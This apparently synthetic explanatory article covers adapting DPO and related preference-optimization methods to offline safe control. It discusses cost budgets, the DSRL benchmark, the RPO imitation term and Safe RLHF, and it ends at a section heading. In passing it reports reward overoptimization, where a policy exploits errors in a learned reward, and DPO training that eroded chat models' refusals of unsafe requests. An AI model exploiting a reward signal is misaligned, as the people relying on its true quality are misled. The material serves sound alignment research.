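# Adapting preference-based alignment from language models to offline safety fine-tuning in sequential control

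## Preference training and offline safe control

Preference-based alignment trains a model on judgments about which of two outputs is better. It is now a routine step in making language models. A person chooses between two answers to the same question, and training makes answers of the chosen kind more probable. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from such comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, is widely used. Offline safe control trains machines that act many times in succession, such as robots, drones and cars, to stay within a limit on unsafe behaviour, using only records of what earlier controllers did. Since 2025, researchers have been adapting the language-model methods to this problem, mostly in simulation.

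Suppose a company has trained a driving controller that gets passengers to their destination quickly but sometimes breaks the speed limit. The company has logs of many drives, some calm and some fast. It wants to stop the speeding and keep journeys short, without training the controller by trial and error on public roads.

### The constrained problem

The controller is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For the car, a state is the situation at one moment, including its position, speed and surrounding traffic, and an action is a movement of the wheel or the pedals. Each action changes the next state, so consequences build up over time. A problem of this kind is called a Markov decision process (MDP). A trajectory is a full recorded run of states and actions, and a segment is a shorter stretch of a trajectory.

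Each step receives a reward and a cost. The reward measures progress on the task, here towards the destination. The cost measures unsafe behaviour, and might be 1 for each second above the speed limit and 0 otherwise. A cost budget sets the largest total cost allowed over a trajectory. Designers could instead subtract a penalty for speeding from the reward, but *Safety through Feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) describes reworking a reward function this way as arduous, which is why they often prefer a separate cost.

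An MDP with a cost and a budget is a constrained MDP. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write its objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ a trajectory that the policy produces, $R(\tau)$ and $C(\tau)$ the sums of reward and cost along it, and $\kappa$ the budget. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all the drives the policy might produce, including the luck of traffic and starting position.

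Under a constraint on that average, a policy can count as safe even if some of its drives go far over budget. With a budget of 25, a policy that incurs no cost on seven drives out of ten and a cost of 80 on the other three satisfies the constraint, because its average cost is 24. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this weakness "safety compensation". *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) instead requires at least a chosen share of trajectories to be acceptable, 90 per cent in its main experiments. The policy in the example would fail that requirement. Most work on adapting preference methods still constrains the average.

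### Why the data are old and the judgments are comparisons

A car learning by trial and error would have to speed to discover the consequences of speeding. More generally, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) note in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* that collecting new data can be unsafe or too expensive. Offline learning avoids this by using only recorded data. However, a new policy will take actions that are not in the logs, so their outcomes cannot be observed there directly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that measuring a learned policy's true value usually still requires interaction with the environment, because estimates from old data tend to be biased or highly variable.

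The other difficulty is specifying the cost function. Most of what people mean by unsafe driving is harder to define than speeding, which can be penalized per second. Low and colleagues give the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. Time spent outside the lane is measurable, but the same deviation is acceptable at low speed around an obstacle and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road, so no fixed cost and threshold fit both cases. A cost for risky overtaking is even harder to write because it has to account for everyone else on the road.

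Experts get this wrong. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined published reward functions for self-driving and compared the totals for two imaginary trajectories, a drive that goes well until it crashes halfway and a car that never leaves its parking space. Nine reward functions allowed the calculation, and seven of them scored the crash higher. The other two did badly on a finer test. Knox and colleagues worked out how many kilometres per collision each function would accept before it favoured staying parked, and none of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.)

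People may find it easier to compare two behaviors than to score each one. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026), which applies a DPO-style loss to logged trajectories, contrasts asking which of two drives was safer with asking someone to rate a drive 7.3 out of 10. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) found comparisons easier for people to give than scores "in some domains". In experiments on a variety of tasks, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that numerical scores were often significantly noisier than comparisons. But a comparison also carries less information than a pair of scores, and the same paper found that comparisons give more accurate estimates only when their own noise is low enough. Whether it is low enough for judgments of road safety depends on the judges and the clips.

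### From a comparison to a probability

To learn from comparisons, a method needs a rule that connects them to some underlying score. Nearly all the work here uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $S(A)$ and $S(B)$ are the scores of two items, the probability that a judge prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{S(A)}}{e^{S(A)}+e^{S(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S(A)-S(B))}}$$

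If the score is the negative of the cost, safer drives score higher. A calm drive with a cost of 1 scores −1, and a faster one with a cost of 3 scores −3. The difference is 2, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.88 that the judge calls the calm drive safer. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.98 when the calm drive scores 4 higher. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

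Christiano and colleagues applied this model to deep reinforcement learning by scoring each clip as the sum of the predicted rewards over its steps. They trained a neural network to predict the rewards by maximizing the probability of the judgments people gave. They also assumed that a judge answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make some mistakes even when the choice is obvious. With that correction, the 0.88 above falls to 0.84, and the probability never exceeds 0.95, however large the gap in score. Their clips lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer a typical query. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies the same formula to driving, with annotators choosing which of two trajectories was more ethically appropriate.

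The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves every probability unchanged. Comparisons can therefore rank drives from safer to less safe, but they cannot by themselves determine which drives are within the budget.

The literature uses three kinds of judgment: reward preferences, cost preferences and safety labels. Suppose the budget is 20 seconds of speeding, and one recorded drive arrives early after 30 seconds over the speed limit while another arrives later after 22. A reward preference compares the drives on the task and favours the earlier arrival. A cost preference compares them on safety, without a numerical score, and favours the later one. A safety label records whether a single drive stayed within its budget, and both drives fail. A method trained only on the cost preference would treat the later drive as an example to follow, even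 though it also exceeded the budget. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method for language models, collects all three kinds of judgment, with helpfulness in place of reward. Gong and colleagues use reward preferences and safety labels but omit cost preferences because they are scarce and expensive to collect.

### Two kinds of data

A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as its state and the whole answer as its action. Comparing two answers doesn't require considering anything that happens afterward, so this is a one-step choice, or contextual bandit. Recorded drives differ from pairs of answers in several ways.

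| | Language model | Driving policy |
|---|---|---|
| A training example | A prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer | A safer drive and a less safe drive |
| Starting point | The same prompt for both answers | Usually a different state for each drive |
| What the judgment covers | One action against another | Hundreds of actions against hundreds of others |
| What an action leads to | Nothing further | New states, in which the policy must act again |

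The different starting points are the least obvious problem. When two answers respond to the same prompt, any difference in quality comes from the answers. But when one drive crosses an empty suburb at dawn and another crosses a city centre at five o'clock, the first may have the lower cost because the road was clear. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that human comparisons are harder to interpret when segments start from different states, though their algorithm still worked. Unlike offline methods, it kept collecting human judgments of new clips from the policy during training, which they found stopped the policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward.

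A judgment that a ten-minute drive was unsafe does not identify which moment made it unsafe. Gong and colleagues add that small errors accumulate over a long sequence of decisions, and they conclude that methods designed for language models do not transfer directly to control.

### The fine-tuning task

The company in the example already has a good driver. Its task is therefore narrower than solving the constrained MDP from nothing. Verma and colleagues state it exactly. The existing policy, which stays frozen as a point of comparison, is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Given a set of recorded trajectories with high reward and low cost, and another with high reward and high cost, the aim is a new policy $\pi_\theta$ such that

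$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa$$

The two conditions are to keep the reward and to bring the cost under budget, and they cannot always both hold. If a car arrives early because it speeds, a car that obeys the limit will arrive later, and no training method can change that. In the data that Liu and colleagues collected, the highest recorded reward tends to rise with cost, most clearly on tasks with little randomness. Equal reward is therefore better treated as a goal to approach, and reported results must include how much reward a method gave up.

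The reference policy often comes from behaviour cloning, the simplest way to learn from logs. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to give the recorded action a higher probability in each recorded state. A policy cloned from fast drives therefore learns to drive fast, even when that means speeding. An obvious fix is to clone only the drives that stayed within budget, and researchers proposing a preference method need to show that it improves on this baseline.

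### The DSRL benchmark

Most of the evidence comes from one collection of simulated tasks, Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), which Liu and colleagues released in 2023. It contains 38 datasets and more than 75,000 trajectories. Twenty-one datasets come from SafetyGymnasium, where simulated robots steer around hazards or run under a speed limit. Eight come from BulletSafetyGym, which has similar tasks with shorter episodes. The other nine come from the driving simulator MetaDrive, which assigns a cost to collisions, leaving the road and speeding. For the robot tasks, Liu and colleagues trained a range of safe-learning algorithms under different cost limits, pooled the recorded runs and thinned out near-duplicates. For the driving tasks, they varied how aggressively a standard driver model behaved.

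Rewards and costs have different scales on different tasks, so the benchmark normalises both:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R_\pi - R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C_\pi}{\kappa}$$

Here $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the policy's average total reward and cost in the simulator, and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest total rewards recorded for the task. A policy counts as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. Researchers still use these measures. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) both report experiments on DSRL. The second paper notes that the criterion limits average cost per episode and does not require every state to be safe.

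Budgets vary between papers, so the figures are less comparable than they look. Liu and colleagues used 20, 40 and 80 for SafetyGymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two suites. The 2026 paper uses 10 for SafetyGymnasium and 5 elsewhere. On SafetyGymnasium, a policy with an average cost of 15 is therefore within all of Liu and colleagues' budgets but 50 per cent over the 2026 paper's. Averaging over three budgets can also hide a failure. If a policy has a cost of 15 at every budget, dividing that cost by budgets of 10, 20 and 40 gives 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. The mean is 0.875, so the policy counts as safe although it exceeds the strictest budget.

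In the cloning baselines, keeping only the safe trajectories lowered both cost and reward. On SafetyGymnasium, cloning all the data gave an average normalised reward of 0.46 and a cost of 3.03, three times the budget. Cloning only the safe trajectories gave a reward of 0.34 and a cost of 0.75. In MetaDrive, the same filter reduced the cost from 2.06 to 0.58 and the reward from 0.42 to 0.18. Even with perfect labels, filtering does not always bring the cost within budget. On one SafetyGymnasium task, in which a car has to drive in circles, the cost was still more than three times the budget after cloning only the safe trajectories.

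DSRL records a cost at every step, and researchers usually compute preferences from it. Verma and colleagues sort trajectories into safe and unsafe by comparing total cost with the budget. Gong and colleagues derive safety labels from recorded costs and reward preferences from recorded rewards, though they also ran a smaller driving study with human judges. Haroon and Fleming (2026) state in *Certified Safety Curation* that every preference in their experiments comes from the true cost. Because the cost is recorded, researchers can measure exactly how unsafe a trained policy is. However, the labels in most of these experiments reflect even a brief burst of speeding and apply the same standard to every drive, which human judgments may not do. These experiments also depend on an existing cost function, although preference-based methods are meant for tasks where one is too hard to write.

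## What is proved for language models that answer in one step

The theory of DPO treats a language model's whole answer as a single action. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the method as a more direct way to optimize the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, to people's comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more probable while keeping the language model close to its starting point. This second stage takes a lot of computation, is often unstable, and requires the model to keep generating answers during training. DPO replaces both stages by training the language model on the recorded comparisons with a single loss.

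### The derivation of DPO

For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with reward $r(x,y)$, RLHF looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ over the answers that $\pi$ produces, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

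This problem has an exact solution. Define a new policy by multiplying each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

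$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this expression into the objective gives, for each prompt, $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimal policy. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is about 2.7 times as large under $\pi_r$ as under the reference policy when $\beta$ is 1, and about 22,000 times as large when $\beta$ is 0.1.

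Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{94}$ answers of 20 tokens. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is therefore the same for both and cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on probabilities the model can compute:

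$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big], \qquad \hat r_i=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)\big)\ \text{ for } i=w,l$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are their rewards implied by the policy in training, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley-Terry curve. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, then with $\beta=1$ the difference inside the brackets is about 1.39, and the implied probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ is 80 per cent. With $\beta=0.1$ it is only 53 per cent.

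Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this rewriting loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy. Under mild assumptions, every such family of rewards has a member of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so a search over policies can reach any reward that could be identified from the comparisons. The prompt-dependent amount cancels only when the two responses being compared share a prompt. This becomes a problem in sequential control, where two recorded drives that begin in different places do not have the same amount to cancel.

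### What a comparison leaves undetermined

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, show a weakness of this loss with an example that has no prompt and three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. (This is not the Liu group that built DSRL.) The dataset contains one comparison, in which a judge preferred $a$ to $b$. Response $c$ is bad and does not appear in the data.

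| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| Reference policy | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.675 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The policy with an added imitation term | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Since $a$ and $b$ have equal reference probabilities, the DPO loss reduces to $\log\left(1+(\pi(b)/\pi(a))^{\beta}\right)$. This is zero when $\pi(b)$ is zero, for any positive $\pi(a)$, so the remaining probability can go to $c$. The DPO policy in the table has the lowest possible loss but is worse than the policy it started from.

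The KL penalty does not prevent this fivefold increase in the probability of $c$. It limits how far a policy moves for a given reward, but the one recorded comparison does not constrain the reward of $c$. The policy in the table is the exact KL-penalised optimum for a reward function that assigns $1.61\beta$ to $c$ and $0.11\beta$ to $a$. This function gives the highest reward to $c$, the worst response, and still fits the comparison perfectly.

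This is a small case of overoptimization, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) define in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* as what happens when a model's true quality falls while its score under the learned reward keeps rising. They attribute it to answers that the data do not cover, where the learned reward can be badly wrong. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) describes the example's weakness more generally. When the DPO loss is computed from a sample of labelled pairs, it leaves the absolute probabilities of answers undetermined. The paper traces this problem to a regularising part of the loss. That part does not depend on the labels, so it could also be estimated using unlabelled answers, but DPO uses only the labelled pairs.

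Liu et al. remedy this by adding an imitation term, a multiple of $-\log\pi(a)$, to the loss. The term penalises any policy that gives $a$ a probability below 1, so probability can no longer drift to $c$. However, the remedy depends on the label. With these rewards, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a judge would prefer $b$ about 38 per cent of the time. If the judge had preferred $b$, the imitation term would have put all the probability on $b$, and the average reward would have been 0.5, again below the reference policy's.

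### Regularized Preference Optimization

People were already adding imitation terms to preference losses because they seemed to help. Liu and colleagues derived one from a principle, which is to choose the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data. In symbols, they solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a^1\sim\pi,\;a^0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[r(x,a^1)-r(x,a^0)\big]-\eta\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)\Big\}$$

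The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains the reward functions under consideration, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)$ is low when $r$ predicts the recorded comparisons well. The number $\eta$ controls how pessimistic the objective is. The expression measures a policy's reward relative to that of a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ because comparisons give information only about differences in reward. In the three-response example, a reward function can score $c$ as low as $\mathcal{R}$ allows without predicting the comparison any worse, so moving probability to $c$ gains nothing under the least favourable reward.

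Solving this directly would mean finding a new worst-case reward for every policy. The derivation avoids that by putting the minimum over rewards outside the maximum over policies. The two orders can give different answers, but they agree here if $\mathcal{R}$ is compact (closed and bounded, for a set described by finitely many numbers) and the objective is "convex-like" over it. Convex-like means that for any weighted average of two rewards' objective values, $\mathcal{R}$ contains a single reward whose objective value is no higher than that average for every policy. A class of linear reward functions can satisfy this. The KL penalty then makes the best policy for each reward unique, so the policy found after the exchange also solves the original problem.

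After the exchange, the inner problem is the one that DPO solves exactly, and its best value is $\beta\log Z(x)$. The baseline contributes $-r(x,a^0)$. Writing that reward in terms of its optimal policy produces a $-\beta\log Z(x)$, and the constant cancels a second time. Apart from a part that training cannot change, only $-\beta\log\pi(a^0|x)$ is left, which is an imitation loss on the baseline's answers. The result is Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO):

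$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \eta\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;a^0\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(a^0|x)\big]$$

The experiments use the distribution of preferred answers in the dataset as the baseline, so the extra term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those answers. This term adds no computation, because DPO already calculates the answers' probabilities. PREFINE later applied the same combination of DPO and supervised fine-tuning to logged trajectories.

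### The guarantee and its assumptions

The theorem compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\pi$ that one might have wanted. The suboptimality gap is the average true reward of $\pi$ minus that of $\hat\pi$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{Gap} \le \frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^{R})^2\,(C_\pi^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $R$ is the largest possible reward, $C_\pi$ measures coverage, and $\iota$ grows slowly with the size of the reward class and the confidence demanded. The result rests on these assumptions:

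- The comparisons form a fixed dataset of independent draws from one distribution.
- Judges choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with a single true reward function behind all their choices.
- That true reward belongs to $\mathcal{R}$, and every reward in $\mathcal{R}$ lies between 0 and $R$.
- The data cover $\pi$. If a reward function is accurate about the differences between recorded answers, it must also be reasonably accurate about the differences between $\pi$'s answers and the baseline's. A larger $C_\pi$ means that errors can grow more in between.
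- For the RPO loss itself, $\mathcal{R}$ must also satisfy the conditions for the exchange, and training must find the exact minimum.

The coverage assumption concerns only the policy in the comparison, which makes it weaker than it may look. In the three-response example, RPO can compete with a policy that always answers $a$ even though $c$ is missing from the data. Huang and colleagues explain that guarantees for methods without built-in pessimism, including DPO, depend on how well the data cover every policy under consideration. The drawback of pessimism is that the theorem would not guarantee finding $c$ even if it were the best response.

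The bound is more useful for seeing how the gap scales than for estimating its size. Halving the gap takes four times as many comparisons, and when $C_\pi$ is large, doubling $C_\pi$ means about sixteen times as many are needed for the same gap. The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is about 14 when rewards run from 0 to 1 and about 22,000 when they run from 0 to 5. The theorem also sets $\eta$ and $\beta$ to specific values that shrink as the data grow, but in practice people tune them. A further result extends the guarantee to a new mix of prompts, with a gap that grows in proportion to the largest factor by which any prompt has become more common than in training. The bound applies to average reward, so it allows an occasional terrible answer, as a budget on average cost does, and it does not limit a separate quantity such as cost.

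### Why changing $\beta$ is not enough

DPO already has a setting for caution, and one might hope that a larger $\beta$ would do the work of the imitation term. The gradient of the loss shows why it does not. For each comparison, a training step moves the policy along

$$\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are again the implied rewards. The factor in front is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. Both it and $\beta$ are plain numbers, so they change the length of the step for that comparison but not its direction. (Over a whole dataset, $\beta$ can still turn the total step a little by giving some comparisons more weight than others.)

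In the three-response example, suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. The DPO direction is then $(+1,-1,0)$, which raises the score of $a$, lowers that of $b$ and leaves that of $c$ unchanged, whatever the value of $\beta$. The imitation term adds a step in the direction $(0.55,-0.45,-0.10)$, which lowers the score of $c$ as well as that of $b$.

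The calculation also shows that DPO training started from the reference policy would never reach the bad policy in the table. Its steps would raise the probability of $a$, and $c$ would become slightly less likely because its score stays fixed while $a$'s rises. The example therefore shows only that the loss permits the bad policy. Whether training reaches such a policy depends on the network, where all responses share parameters and widening the gap between two responses' scores also changes the scores of others.

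### When preferred answers become less likely

In real language models, the probability of preferred answers often falls during DPO training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and reproduced it even with one prompt and one-token answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. They attribute the fall to similarity between the network's internal representations of the two answers, with greater similarity causing a larger fall.

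They then used DPO to train two chat models, with the sole aim of making them refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each request, and a refusal counted as better than compliance. But the models were already fairly safe, so for over 70 per cent of the requests the comparison only ranked one refusal above another. After training, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct had dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Adding an imitation term prevented the drop, which supports RPO. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the most distinct answers raised the refusal rate further than the imitation term did. Training on a log of drives might carry the same risk if most pairs are two similar, acceptable journeys, though these experiments involved only text.

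Later papers confirm that the probability of chosen answers falls, but they differ on what this means. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the fall on test data as well as training data. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of it to a few outlier tokens whose probability collapses, and reports that a regulariser aimed at these tokens kept the likelihood of chosen answers roughly steady. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that some of the fall is a normal part of learning. Chosen answers often lie where the reference policy concentrates its probability, so a policy that learns to answer in more varied ways must spread probability away from them. Razin and colleagues likewise call displacement benign when the probability goes to answers that are just as good. A fall is therefore a reason to check where the probability went, but is not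 in itself evidence of overoptimization, although Liu's group tended to treat it as such.

### Tests of the imitation term

Liu and colleagues tested RPO in 2024 on two versions of Zephyr, a family of open chat models with about 7 billion parameters. The beta version started from a Mistral model and was trained on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons covering about 60,000 prompts. The gemma version started from Google's Gemma and was trained on a smaller mixture of datasets. In both versions, preferred answers stayed more probable under RPO than under DPO. GPT-4 scored the answers on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, two tests of chat quality.

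| Test | Reference | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta: MT-Bench, score from 1 to 10 | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Beta: AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate (%) | 7.19 | 21.15 | 23.28 |
| Gemma: MT-Bench, score from 1 to 10 | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Gemma: AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate (%) | 8.35 | 15.36 | 15.51 |
| Gemma: GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 45.4 | 45.3 | 49.9 |
| Gemma: ARC Challenge, science questions (%) | 45.8 | 50.0 | 49.8 |
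| Gemma: MBPP, short programs (%) | 50.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 |

Most of the improvement over the reference came from DPO, and the imitation term added a little. In direct comparisons on 150 held-out examples, GPT-4 favoured RPO over DPO 56 to 44 for beta and 54 to 46 for gemma. The margin of error is about 8 points, so neither result rules out a tie. The clearest gain was in mathematics, from a variant that averages the imitation term over the answer's tokens. That variant closely resembles Reasoning Preference Optimization, a separate method from 2024 that *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) and other papers also abbreviate to RPO.

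Later tests mostly show that the term steadies training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that training with it worked better than DPO on Alpaca-7B, although both methods did worse than a reinforcement learning method that can try out new answers. In video generation, *Reg-DPO* (2025) reports smoother training and less drift from the reference. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that the decline in preferred answers was largely suppressed when training included an imitation term, but still reports lost ability on some tasks. It also cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat plain DPO after correction for multiple testing.

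The weight of the imitation term is hard to choose. In the three-response example, any positive weight is enough because one policy minimises both parts of the loss. With many comparisons and a real network, the parts can conflict. *Rethinking DPO*, a 2025 analysis of rejected responses, shows that a weight large enough to correct DPO's flaw fully lets imitation dominate the updates, which raises the risk of overfitting. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got its best result on AlpacaEval 2.0 at 0.03. *LookAlike* (2025), which trains models to write plausible wrong options for mathematics tests, alternates between imitation and DPO steps instead of adding the losses. It got more consistent results this way than with RPO.

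### Where the proof stops short of practice

RPO's guarantee relies on exchanging a maximum and a minimum, which requires convexity. The most serious challenge to the guarantee comes from Huang and colleagues, who point out that this convexity does not hold for large language models, because the average of two networks' outputs is generally not the output of any third network of the same size. They prove that without convexity, DPO with an imitation term can fail to achieve a guarantee that requires the data to cover only the comparison policy. The version they analyse imitates answers drawn from the reference policy, which RPO's theory allows as a baseline, while the Zephyr experiments imitated preferred answers.

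χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the ratio plus its logarithm. For an answer that has become five times as probable as under the reference, this term is 6.6 instead of 1.6, so large departures from the reference require a much larger implied reward. This gives a guarantee that depends on single-policy coverage and does not need convexity.

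Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, object that the guarantees for both χPO and RPO depend on knowing, at least approximately, the policy that generated the data. That policy is often unknown. The answers in UltraFeedback, for example, come from a mixture of models, some of them proprietary. The objection seems stronger against χPO, which assumes that the reference policy produced the data. RPO's loss needs only examples of preferred answers, and its theorem requires the data to cover those answers but doesn't require anyone to know their probabilities.

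PEPO trains several policies on separate parts of the data and gives an answer high probability only if all of them do. In the PEPO paper's tests on AlpacaEval 2.0, with each method at its best point in training, PEPO beat the initial Llama-3-8B model 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 70.7 for χPO and 69.7 for DPO with an imitation term. For Mistral-7B the figures were 87.2, 82.8 and 72.4. Plain DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs (passes through the data) and then fell sharply. Stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best model.

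PEPO's proof covers only problems small enough that every prompt and answer can be listed in a table. Barla and colleagues say it is an open problem to find a DPO-like method with a guarantee for general policy classes when the data source is unknown. All of these proofs also assume a one-step choice, and Huang and colleagues leave the extension to general MDPs for future work.

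## How a separate safety signal is used in language models

The guarantees for DPO and RPO assume that every choice a judge makes reflects one true reward. This assumption is harder to justify in safety training, because an answer can be both helpful and harmful. *Safe RLHF* gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is more helpful because it is complete and well organised, while the other is safer because it refuses and mentions the legal risks. A judge who must pick the better answer has to decide how much help outweighs how much harm, and judges will differ.

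Safe RLHF compared overall preferences with separate judgments of helpfulness and safety. Crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed with each other 61.65 per cent of the time. When they judged the two qualities separately, they agreed 69.00 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 per cent on safety. Training on the overall preferences made a model clearly more helpful, but it improved harmlessness far less than training on the separate judgments did.

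Expert judges have the same difficulty. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 736 clinicians made 26,804 blind comparisons of medical answers and rated the answers on harmlessness and accuracy. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0 per cent of ratings, compared with 6.8 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B, which was near the bottom of the preference ranking. The models did not all answer the same questions, so these figures do not show which model is safer. Surface features, such as length and clarity, explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than their own ratings of harmlessness and accuracy did, which is more direct evidence of the problem.

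### Why comparisons cannot locate a budget

Asking judges separately which option is safer removes the conflict with helpfulness, but it does not show whether either is safe enough. Suppose the cost budget for a drive is 20, and judges follow the Bradley-Terry model as before.

| Cost of drive A | Cost of drive B | Probability that a judge calls A safer | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 15 | 0.95 | Both |
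| 18 | 21 | 0.95 | Only A |
| 22 | 25 | 0.95 | Neither |

The rows differ only by an amount added to both costs, so people's judgments would be the same in each row, however many comparisons they make. For language models, that amount can also vary between prompts, so a fitted cost of 2 might mean "safe" for one prompt and "unsafe" for another.

The fitted scale also has no natural unit. Attentive judges produce a larger fitted gap between the same two drives than careless judges do, so a budget in seconds of speeding has no fixed place on the scale. A safety label provides a reference point. If someone also labels A as within budget and B as over budget, only the middle row of the table remains possible.

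### How Safe RLHF fits a cost model

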